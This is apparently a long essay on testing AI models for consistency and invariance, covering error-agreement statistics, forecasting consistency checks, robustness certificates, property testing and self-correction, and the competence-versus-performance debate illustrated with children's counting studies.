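"Consistent" here means right in every wording. A model that rejected a true theorem in all its wordings would be perfectly invariant on that theorem, but it would be scored as a failure. The score therefore depends on accuracy. If a model has an independent probability p of being right on each of six wordings, it is right on all six with probability p<sup>6</sup>. Haiku was 86 per cent accurate and DeepSeek 96.4 per cent, which gives 0.86<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.40 and 0.964<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.80. A gap of 10 points in accuracy would by itself produce a gap of 40 points in consistency, more than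 the 32 observed. *FormInv* gets almost the same figure, 40.3 points, by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among the questions.

Both models exceeded the prediction, Haiku by 10 points and DeepSeek by 2. Across the models, observed consistency averaged about 9 points more than shuffling would give, because errors bunched on particular theorems. One would expect this if a model's failures depend more on the theorem than on the wording. For a model that makes many mistakes, this bunching is better evidence about invariance than the headline score, although differences in difficulty between theorems would also produce it.

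To control for difficulty, *FormInv* also reports results for the 43 theorems that every model got right in their original wording. DeepSeek rejected 4.7 per cent of these in at least one rewording, and Haiku rejected 41.9 per cent. One flip is enough for a theorem to count, so these figures are higher than the flip rates per answer. If flips were independent across six rewordings, a flip rate of about 9 per cent per rewording would produce Haiku's figure, and less than 1 per cent would produce DeepSeek's. The control removes differences in which theorems the models get right in the original wording, but the figures still compound each model's error rate over several rewordings.

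The difference between the two models is still real, since it reappeared on a larger set of 84 shared theorems, where the figures were 9.5 and 41.7 per cent. The flips were also consistent rather than random. When the researchers asked Haiku each question eight times, it flipped on 37.5 per cent of the theorems it had got right in their original wording, and on 35.4 per cent it rejected some rewording at least three-quarters of the time.

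All the theorems are true, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score for both accuracy and consistency. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a subtly false version of each theorem and tested two models on both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93 per cent right and Haiku 89 per cent, with true and false statements weighted equally. Always answering "true" would score 50 per cent. Both models were more consistent on the false statements than on the true ones.

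Mistakes in the test can look like inconsistency in the model. *FormInv* checked 15 rewordings from one category and found that seven had changed the theorem's meaning, for example by turning "if" into "exactly when". To find such mistakes, it looked for rewordings that most models failed after passing the original. In MathCheck, an existing test, this method flagged four faulty rewordings in 129 groups of questions, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models. But the method assumes that models seldom make the same mistake, so it could also discard a sound rewording that misleads most of them.

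### Agreement among errors

These scores do not suit a model that is mostly wrong. Yan and colleagues' count ignores pairs with two wrong answers, and *FormInv*'s main score treats them as failures whether or not they match. In a true-or-false test, two wrong answers to equivalent questions have to match, so matching reveals nothing. When more answers are possible, two wrong answers can differ, but the scoring can still hide the difference. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) lets testers label responses as correct, incorrect or abstaining before measuring consistency, and with those labels two different wrong answers would count as agreement.

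A better statistic uses only the pairs on which both answers are wrong. Let a be the share of these pairs whose answers match, and c the share that would match by chance. Then (a − c)/(1 − c) is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of scale to compare what models generate with how they evaluate it, and sets a different chance level for each type of test.

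For example, suppose two models output only the last digit of a sum. A tester gives each model 1,000 pairs of numbers in both orders, with these results.

| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | 6 |
| Exactly one right | 139 | 139 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 760 | 95 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 95 | 760 |

Both models have an accuracy of about 7.5 per cent, and counting pairs with exactly one right answer would give them the same score. There are nine possible wrong digits, so if each is equally likely, c = 1/9. For model X, a = 760/855 = 8/9, and the statistic is (8/9 − 1/9)/(8/9) = 0.875. For model Y, a = 95/855 = 1/9, and the statistic is zero. Their flip rates also differ, at 23 and 90 per cent. Model X has a regular fault, like the pupil with the carrying rule, while model Y's wrong answers match no more often than guesses would.

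The value of c has to reflect how often the model gives each wrong answer. Suppose that, when model X is wrong, it answers 0 in 60 per cent of cases and each of the other eight wrong digits in 5 per cent. Two unrelated wrong answers would then match with probability 0.6<sup>2</sup> + 8 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.38, and the statistic would fall to 0.82. For a machine that always answers 0, c = 1 and the statistic is appropriately undefined, because its matching answers carry no information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes a similar effect in true-or-false judgements, where a judge that says "true" more often agrees with others on more false statements by default.

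One way to estimate c is to shuffle the wrong answers to B + A among the pairs and count how many still match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a similar shuffle to compare the errors of different models, because the models favoured certain positions in a list of options. In long additions, the tester should shuffle the size of the error instead of the answer. If most of a model's errors come from a missed carry in the tens column, most of its wrong answers will be too low by 100, and two independent slips on the same sum will often match.

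*Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* instead replaces addition with an invented operation whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs but is otherwise random. The researchers trained small models on one ordering of a set of inputs and tested them on others. No calculation could produce the right result, so a model could do well only by carrying over what it had learned from the first ordering. The training also included operations for which order matters, so that the models could not succeed by ignoring order everywhere. This method tests commutativity separately from skill at adding, but it works only for models that the tester trains from scratch.

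Recent models often repeat their errors exactly. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and varied the questions in ten ways, such as rewording them or reordering the options. About 91 per cent of the answers were right. Of the 2,014 errors, 60 per cent came with highly consistent answers across the variants, and in 78 per cent of those cases every variant produced the same wrong answer. Chance cannot explain much of this consistency. In the one dataset where the models had to produce a number instead of choosing an option, wrong answers would seldom match by luck, yet 83 per cent of errors were in the highly consistent group. One of the ten variations needs separate treatment because it reversed the question's meaning, so repeating an answer there shows a lack of sensitivity to the change.

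Different models also share errors. Both models in that study were wrong and highly consistent on the same 159 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on a public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Shared errors are relevant to *FormInv*'s method for finding faulty rewordings, and they make asking a second model a poor way to catch a consistent error.

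### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Consistent answers are still more likely to be right. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 34 per cent of low-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 6 per cent of high-consistency answers. Most errors were in the high-consistency group only because it contained nine in ten of the answers. Discarding the low-consistency answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent.

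The same link appears when researchers compare models instead of answers. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested 150 image classifiers on eight sets of pictures. They introduced a measure called effective invariance, which can be calculated without knowing the right category. It is zero if a classifier puts a picture and its altered version in different categories, and otherwise it is the square root of the product of the two confidence levels. A classifier that labels a photograph "dog" with 90 per cent confidence and the rotated version "dog" with 40 per cent confidence gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

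Effective invariance to rotation correlated with accuracy at above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and invariance to removing colour correlated at above 0.8. On unusual pictures such as sketches, the correlation was weaker when the measure ignored confidence and checked only whether the categories matched. Including confidence makes the measure better at predicting accuracy but less pure as a measure of invariance, because a classifier whose answers always match still gets a low score if its confidence is low.

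People had trained these networks to classify well, and more training data tended to improve both properties. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to ignore rotation might not fit the pattern. Such networks have the invariance before any training, like a network that is commutative by design.

Among weak models, the less accurate ones can be more consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with consistency under rewording and found a correlation of 0.79 among larger language models but −0.51 among smaller ones. Plotted together, the results form a U. The formula 2p(1 − p) gives the same shape upside down, but a weak model could also be consistent because it habitually chooses the same option regardless of the question. Consistency is therefore least useful as a guide to accuracy for the models whose understanding is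 in doubt.

### Checks without an answer key

When nobody knows the right answer to a question, consistency is one of the few things a tester can check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies metamorphic testing to such questions. If a model's answers violate a relation that correct answers must satisfy, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not show which. For example, a forecaster has made a mistake if it gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage.

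A system can be extremely good at its task and still violate an invariance that a beginner could state. Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person and rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Yet doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20 per cent of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

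Passing a check proves much less than failing one. A program that rated every position as a draw would pass all of the chess checks. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model may have failures the checks don't find, and that people should not fully trust a future model merely because it passes simple checks.

Passing one check is also little evidence that a model will pass the others. When GPT-4 separately forecast the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, the two summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 on 10.9 per cent of questions. Telling the model to consider the opposite question as well cut this to 2.9 per cent, but the share of questions on which rewording changed the forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

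Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether such checks could predict accuracy before the events took place. They scored inconsistency partly by the guaranteed profit a gambler could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The researchers then compared these scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

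The correlation between violations and the Brier score varied widely between checks. It was strongest for the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both, at 0.69 to 0.92 depending on the questions and the scoring method. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to one, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.67. For all ten checks combined, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. Part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting, but error rates on a general knowledge test predicted the Brier score less well, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55.

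A forecaster that always said 50 per cent would pass seven of the ten checks, including the one on opposites. It would fail the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may help explain why the conditional rule was the better guide, just as the add-one relation ruled out more of the adding machines than the swap test did. The correlations exclude forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50 per cent. Paleka and colleagues left them out because including them would have unfairly favoured the result they were testing for.

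They also tried to make a forecaster more consistent by adjusting GPT-4o mini's answers until a gambler could no longer profit from them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably do better on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. Removing a contradiction can even make a forecast worse. If a model gives a 60 per cent chance both to an event and to its opposite, changing both to 50 per cent makes them consistent, but if the event happens, the new forecast for it is less accurate than the old one.

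## What a certificate can guarantee

A model that passes a consistency check may still have failures that the check missed. A certificate puts an upper bound on how many failures there can be over a stated range of inputs. Researchers obtain certificates in three main ways, each of which gives a different guarantee.

| Method | What it guarantees | Over which inputs | What the tester must assume |
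|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a region | The answer stays the same | Every input within a certain distance of a given one | Changes of that size should not affect the answer |
| Statistical bound | A property fails no more often than a stated rate | Inputs drawn at random from one distribution | The draws are independent and the scoring is correct |
| Property test | The model agrees with some function of a given kind on nearly all inputs | The whole range, with every input equally likely | The draws are independent and the concept has the right algebraic structure |

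None of these methods can show that a model's answers are right unless the tester already knows something about the right answers.

### Proof over a region

Randomized smoothing turns an existing image classifier, f, into a new one, g, whose answers resist small changes to the image. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much an image can change before g's answer might change.

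Suppose that f gives its most common answer on at least a share p<sub>A</sub> of noisy copies, and gives no other answer on more than a share p<sub>B</sub>. Then g gives the same answer for every image within this distance of x:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5) = 0 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by about 0.03 each.

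The proof is easiest to follow with only two classes, A and B. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The proof assumes only that f answers A on at least a share p<sub>A</sub> of the original cloud. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with every A on the side that the cloud is leaving. That boundary lies σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) from x. If d is smaller than this, more than half of the new cloud is still on the A side, so g still answers A. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any classifier, however complicated. No larger distance can be guaranteed from this information, because for any larger movement, some f with the same shares would make g change its answer.

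Nobody can calculate p<sub>A</sub> exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely answer and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p<sub>A</sub>, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. The proof therefore has a statistical step, but the tester generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly. The conclusion covers every image in the region, including any an attacker chooses.

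This argument does not depend on the correct label. If f classifies most noisy copies of a cat image as "dog", the certificate guarantees the answer "dog" throughout the region. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes images altered so that a smoothed classifier gets them wrong, and measures the strength of each attack by the size of the region in which the classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer.

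A classifier that answers "dog" to every image has p<sub>A</sub> = 1 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0, so its radius is unlimited. According to Cohen and colleagues, only a classifier that gives the same answer almost everywhere can reach p<sub>A</sub> = 1, so the largest possible certificate belongs to a classifier that ignores its input. Sampling could not establish an unlimited radius, because even 100,000 identical answers certify only about 3.8σ.

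To measure accuracy, the researchers had to compare g's answers with known labels. They counted an image only if g classified it correctly and the radius was at least a given size. These are their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Images classified correctly | Classified correctly and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
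| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

The constant classifier would score about 0.1 per cent in both columns at every radius. For a radius of 3, g needed four times as much noise as for a radius of 0.5, and the extra noise made it less accurate. Even for the images in the last column, the answer is right throughout the region only if no change of that size alters what the picture shows. That assumption failed for the certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

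A radius is of little use for addition, because two sums can be as close as possible, like 328 + 917 and 329 + 917, and still need different answers. Proofs about the inside of a large model are also hard to get. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with many more than 100,000 internal values. Apart from proofs built from a model's mechanism, which a later section covers, researchers mostly certify language models by treating them as black boxes and testing them on random inputs.

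### Bounds from random tests

If a model violates a property on a share v of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − v)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any v for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest v they can't rule out satisfies (1 − v)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so v = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. For large n this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

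Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. After 50 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be 6 per cent. The same rule gave the limit of 0.3 per cent for an adding model that passes the swap test 1,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million passes, and no number of random tests can bring it to zero.

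When some tests fail, the usual method is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). If k of n tests fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have that chance. For 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. If k is zero, the upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the interval splits the 5 per cent chance of error between the two limits.

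The method works just as well on a model that is usually wrong. The two last-digit adders from the previous section flipped on 234 and 899 of 1,000 pairs. These counts give intervals of about 21 to 26 per cent and 88 to 92 per cent, so a tester could certify that one is far more consistent than the other.

A system can also achieve a clean record by doing very little. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested rules for deciding when a small language model should answer a question and when it should decline. One rule let through none of the 41 questions of one kind that it should have stopped, and none of the 22 of another kind. The 95 per cent upper limits on its rates of wrongly letting questions through were 7 and 13 per cent, as the rule of three predicts. But it let through only 12 per cent of the questions it should have. Another rule wrongly let through 6 of the 22, so its guarantee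 for that kind was much weaker, with an upper limit of 47 per cent, but it let through 88 per cent of the questions it should have.

### Certifying language models

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) applied these intervals to question answering. It used a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug treats which disease. For each certificate, a program drew random chains of linked facts from a fixed starting point. For each chain, it gave the model text about every item and asked a multiple-choice question about where the chain ended. Each certificate used 250 such prompts and had 95 per cent confidence.

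In a harder version, the program shuffled the order of the text and added passages meant to distract the model. The table gives the average lower and upper limits on the chance of a right answer for four models of the time.

| Model | General knowledge, plain | General knowledge, shuffled with distractors | Medicine, plain | Medicine, shuffled with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
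| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Llama (3B) | 43–55% | 27–39% | 80–89% | 70–80% |
| Llama (1B) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's chance of a right answer on general knowledge fell by about 15 points when the text was shuffled and contained distractors. A certificate for plain prompts would not have shown this drop. The harder version changed the order of the text, the added passages and the wrong options all at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop was due to order, which should not affect the answer. The limits also do not measure invariance, because a model that gave the same wrong answer however the program arranged the text would still get a lower score.

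These certificates guarantee a rate of correct answers, and calling that rate comprehension requires a separate argument. Chaudhary and colleagues define knowledge comprehension as the ability to find relevant information and reason over it to answer questions correctly. The published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), calls this ability reading comprehension, but the mathematics is the same under either name.

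*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing such certificates. A Lumos program describes how to draw a random prompt and judge the response, then repeats this many times and calculates the interval. The runs must be independent, so the judge must not use information from earlier cases or change its standards between runs. The result also depends on the judge's accuracy, which Lumos does not check.

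Lumos can certify invariance as well as accuracy. One program gives a model two prompts that differ only in whether the engineer is male or female, and the judge checks whether the responses differ in a biased way.

The researchers used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about pictures, Llava-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on simulated driving scenes. They drew 200 scenes for each certificate. When they asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL's chance of answering correctly was between 78 and 88 per cent in clear weather and between 3 and 10 per cent in heavy rain, which they call a critical safety failure.

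The road was always clear in these scenes, so the right answer was always "yes". A model that ignored the picture and always said "yes" would have received an interval of 98 to 100 per cent. In one reported failure, Qwen2-VL replied that a right turn was "not advisable" because visibility was poor. That is wrong if the question is whether anything blocks the turn, but a cautious driver might say the same. The certificate establishes that the model seldom gave the expected answer in rain, but not that it failed to see that the road was clear.

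The right answer to another question, whether the vehicle needed to stop, depended on whether there was a barrier ahead. On this question, rain raised Qwen2-VL's interval from 49–61 per cent to 79–90 per cent. Llava scored only 19–30 per cent on it in clear weather, although it scored 89–96 per cent on right turns. If half the scenes had a barrier, always giving the same answer would have scored 50 per cent. Certificates for tasks with one fixed answer are therefore weak evidence of whether a model is responding to the scene.

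### The choice of distribution

A statistical certificate holds only for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Suppose only one sum in 10,000 in a tester's distribution includes a number of 57 or more. A model that computed quus, which matches addition only when both numbers are below 57, would pass 1,000 random tests of addition about 90 per cent of the time. The tester could then truthfully certify that the model's error rate on sums drawn this way was below 0.3 per cent, even though it would be wrong on every sum with a number of 57 or more.

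Real models also do worse when the questions change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes thresholds for how confident a model must be before its answer counts. The researchers set these on ARC, a collection of school science questions, to keep the error rate below 20 per cent. With the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, all five models exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

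The distribution also includes the way a model produces its answers. In another Lumos experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues measured how often two small models kept an email address private when the prompt pressed them to reveal it. When they judged one response to each prompt, both models kept the address private between 94 and 99 per cent of the time. They then bounded the probability of this across every response the models could have generated. On average, the bounds were 39 and 90 per cent for one model, and 52 and 76 per cent for the other.

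For these reasons, *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which tests how well language models choose between software tools, states each of its bounds for a named distribution. Even with the right distribution, such a bound limits only the average failure rate. If a model fails on 0.3 per cent of inputs, someone who knows which ones can make it fail every time.

### Testing for a whole rule

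Property testing draws a stronger conclusion from random tests by using the structure of the concept. The classic example, from *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994), concerns linear functions, which satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Modulo N, where only the remainder after dividing by N counts, these are exactly the functions c·x, where c is a fixed whole number. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) points out that "linear" in this sense excludes functions with a constant added, such as c·x + 1.

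To test whether a program computes a linear function, one picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third. If they do for nearly all pairs, the program must agree with some linear function on nearly all inputs. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues define the subject in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* as the study of how the share of pairs that fail the test relates to the share of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function.

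A short proof shows why one limits the other. Let δ be the share of pairs that fail, and suppose that δ is less than 1/6. For any x and random r and s, f(x + r) − f(r) usually equals f(x + s) − f(s), because f(x + r) + f(s) and f(x + s) + f(r) both equal f(x + r + s) unless one of two random checks fails, which happens with probability at most 2δ. So f(x + r) − f(r) must take a single value, called g(x), for at least a share 1 − 2δ of all r.

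The function g is exactly linear. For any x and y, each of these equations fails for at most a share 2δ of all r:

- g(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)
- g(y) = f(x + y + r) − f(x + r)
- g(x + y) = f(x + y + r) − f(r)

Since 6δ is less than 1, at least one r satisfies all three equations, which together give g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). The function f is also close to g. If f(x) differs from g(x), the test on x and r fails for more than two-thirds of all r. The overall failure rate is at most δ, so f and g can differ on at most a fraction 1.5δ of inputs.

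If 300 random pairs produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate δ is below 1 per cent. If so, the program agrees with a single linear function on at least 98.5 per cent of inputs, even if N has 100 digits. An ordinary statistical bound from the same tests would limit only how often the relation fails.

The test does not show which linear function the program is close to. A program that always outputs 0 passes every time, because 0·x is linear. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second check that addresses this. For a program meant to compute the remainder of x modulo R, the tester also checks that the output goes up by 1 when x goes up by 1. For a program meant to compute c·x, the output should go up by c, so the tester must know c. This is the same kind of relation that separated the adding machines earlier.

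### Correcting a program with its own answers

If a program is close to a linear function, its outputs can be used to correct its mistakes. Suppose a program P should compute c·x modulo N but is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. To find c·x for a particular x, one can pick a random r and calculate P(x + r) − P(r). If both outputs are right, this equals c·(x + r) − c·r = c·x.

For example, let N be 1,000 and c be 7, and suppose P wrongly gives 0 for x = 12. If r is 500, P(512) should be 584 and P(500) should be 500. The difference is 84, which is 7 × 12.

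Since r is random, x + r is random too, so each has a 10 per cent chance of being an input that P gets wrong. Both outputs are therefore right at least 80 per cent of the time for every x, including those on which P fails. If one repeats this 15 times, the majority answer is wrong only if at least eight attempts are wrong, which has a probability of at most about 0.4 per cent. With 31 attempts, this probability falls to about 0.01 per cent. The guarantee requires P to be wrong on less than a quarter of inputs, because otherwise half or more of the attempts could fail.

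Randomized smoothing also takes a majority vote over random changes to the input, but the noisy copies are all close to the original. If f is wrong throughout that neighbourhood, g is wrong too. Here the random inputs come from the whole range, so a cluster of errors around x cannot determine the majority.

The method extends beyond c·x. To multiply x and y modulo N, one splits each number at random into two parts and adds P's answers for the four products of the parts. If P is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four answers are right at least three-quarters of the time. Warmbrand lists the functions for which a similar method works, including whole-number multiplication, modular exponentiation, and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over a finite field. They share a property called random self-reducibility, which means one can easily calculate the answer for any input from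 the answers for random inputs.

A program can even be wrong on every input and still yield the right answers. Suppose the right answer is c·x modulo N, with N greater than 1, and the program returns P(x) = c·x + 1 modulo N. Its accuracy is zero, but P(x + r) − P(r) = (c·(x + r) + 1) − (c·r + 1) = c·x, so a single attempt always recovers the right answer. The program fails the linearity test on every pair, because P(x) + P(y) exceeds P(x + y) by 1. It would pass a slightly different test, of whether P(x + r) − P(r) is the same for every r.

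### Whether this amounts to understanding

These examples show that behaviour alone can determine what an inaccurate program is computing. Two different linear functions modulo N agree on at most half of all inputs. The program that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs therefore agrees with c·x on 90 per cent and with any other linear function on at most 60 per cent. A tester who knew only that the target was linear could work out which function it was and treat every departure from it as an error. Kripke's quus is a problem because a limited set of answers fits many rules, but if the required kind of rule has enough structure and the tester can query random inputs from the whole range, only one rule of that kind fits.

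The outputs of the program that is wrong everywhere fit c·x + 1 perfectly, so they don't by themselves show that the program is making mistakes. To conclude that it is a faulty version of c·x, the tester must also assume that 0 should give 0. Similarly, the adding machine that computes a + b + 1 might be a faulty adder or a correct program for a different task.

One objection is that the tester does the correcting. When P computes c·x + 1 instead of c·x, it never produces the right answer, and the tester knows that subtracting two outputs will remove the error. Warmbrand's guide partly meets this objection by requiring the correcting procedure to differ from a program for the function itself. The procedure for c·x only adds, subtracts and counts votes. It does not contain c, so that information must come from P. But c is a single number, and a piece of paper with c written on it would supply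 the same information.

For addition, the objection is much stronger. One could recover a + b from the faulty adding machine by using it to compute (a + r) + (b + s) and r + s, then subtracting. But computing a + r and b + s already requires addition. Someone who can do that doesn't need the machine, and its success after correction is no evidence that it can add.

How P produces its answers also matters. Someone could store the right value of c·x for every x in a table and then overwrite 10 per cent of the entries at random. The table would do as well on every test as a program that multiplies and sometimes makes errors, and the same procedure would correct it. If understanding requires a general procedure, as Millière and Rathkopf's account of competence at addition suggests, these tests cannot establish it when N is small. They are more informative when N is large. No table could hold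 an entry for every 100-digit number, so a program that passes on random numbers of that size must be calculating in some way, though the tests would not show how.

Most everyday concepts lack the structure that makes this possible. Correcting a classifier's answer for a photograph of a dog in the same way would require turning the photograph into several random pictures whose labels together determine the original label, and nobody knows how to do that. The closest substitute is to reword a question or alter a picture slightly several times and take the majority answer. This cannot remove errors that persist through such changes, and most errors did persist in Zhang and colleagues' study of finance questions.

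## Whether understanding requires being right

An inaccurate model could still understand a concept if understanding is an ability that other faults can hide. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Understanding a concept is a competence, meaning an underlying ability.
2. How a system does on a test depends on its competence and on other factors, such as memory, attention and reading the question correctly.
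3. Those other factors can fail while the competence remains intact.

If all three are true, even a long run of wrong answers doesn't prove that a system lacks the concept, because a single fault might cause them all. But a system that lacks the concept also gives wrong answers, so anyone who thinks that a particular inaccurate model understands it still needs positive evidence.

### Testing the premises

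In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², and gets 76 per cent because it ignores air friction. Someone who equates understanding with test performance will favour the table, but someone who thinks understanding depends on a system's internal workings may favour the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time.

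Few people would say that a person's understanding is just a high score. A mathematician with a fever may fail an exam and still understand mathematics. Even people who define understanding by what a system can do may count what it would do on other tests or under better conditions. If understanding were just a high score, the argument's first premise would be false.

Scores depend on more than competence. Beger and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 60.2 per cent on their grid puzzles under strict marking. Its score rose to 72.5 per cent when they also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as with commas between the rows.

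The premise that other factors can fail on their own is plausible, but it lets a determined defender blame almost any error on something other than competence. A tester can check such an explanation by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether performance improves. If a model only leaves off minus signs, most of its answers should be correct when the sign is ignored, as they were for OLMo-2-13B. But the help must not supply the competence itself, as a calculator would by correcting a model's sums whether or not the model could add.

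### Children who miscount

Psychologists have long had the same argument about children. In a test by the psychologist Jean Piaget, a child agrees that two rows contain the same number of counters. The experimenter then spreads out one row and repeats the question. Children under about six or seven often say that the longer row now has more. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand that moving objects does not change their number. This is an invariance test in which the irrelevant change is the spacing of the counters.

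Critics replied that hearing the same question twice may suggest to a child that the first answer was wrong. In 1974, McGarrigle and Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the row instead, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask again. Many more children then answered correctly. But a child who was watching the teddy and missed the change would also pass, as would one who always said "the same". To rule out both cases, the tester also needs a sensitivity test, such as having the teddy take away a counter.

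The debate about counting is closer to the case of an inaccurate model. *Can you help me count these pennies?* lists five principles of counting that the psychologists Gelman and Gallistel identified in 1978. Each object gets exactly one number word, the words come in a fixed order, the last word gives the number of objects, any collection of things can be counted, and the objects can be counted in any order. Gelman and Gallistel argued that children start with these principles and use them to learn to count, rather than working them out from practice.

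Some of their evidence came from children who miscounted, as *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006) explains. Some young children count with a list of their own, such as "one, three, four, six", always in that order. A child with this list would say there were "four" ducks when there were three, whichever duck came first. Like the pupil with the carrying rule, such a child is inaccurate but invariant. Anyone who knew the list could translate the child's answers into the right ones, which suggests that the child lacks only the usual words.

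The claim that children know order doesn't matter has less support. Briars and Siegler (1984) had children judge a puppet's counting, and many rejected correct but unusual counts, such as ones that jumped around the row. In *The Relationship between the Order-Irrelevance Principle and Counting Skill* (1993), several children seemed unsure what would happen if they counted again, and tiredness, inattention and a wish to please the experimenter were unlikely explanations. So a child may get the same total in any order without knowing that it has to be the same.

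The psychologist Karen Wynn found stronger evidence against Gelman and Gallistel in the early 1990s by asking children for particular numbers of toys. For about a year after they memorised a short list of number words, some children could reliably give only one toy, and others no more than two or three. If Wynn asked for more, the number they gave was unrelated to her request. They rarely counted the toys. When their own count showed that the number was wrong, some insisted that it was right, or counted "1, 2, 5" to finish on the word she wanted.

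Defenders of Gelman and Gallistel replied that Wynn's task was too hard, because the child must remember a number while counting out toys. In 1993 Gelman devised an easier task, in which children said what was on a card with up to seven stickers. Between 70 and 90 per cent of young three-year-olds passed, but they needed to count correctly and give a matching answer on only half of the cards. Some might also have passed Wynn's task.

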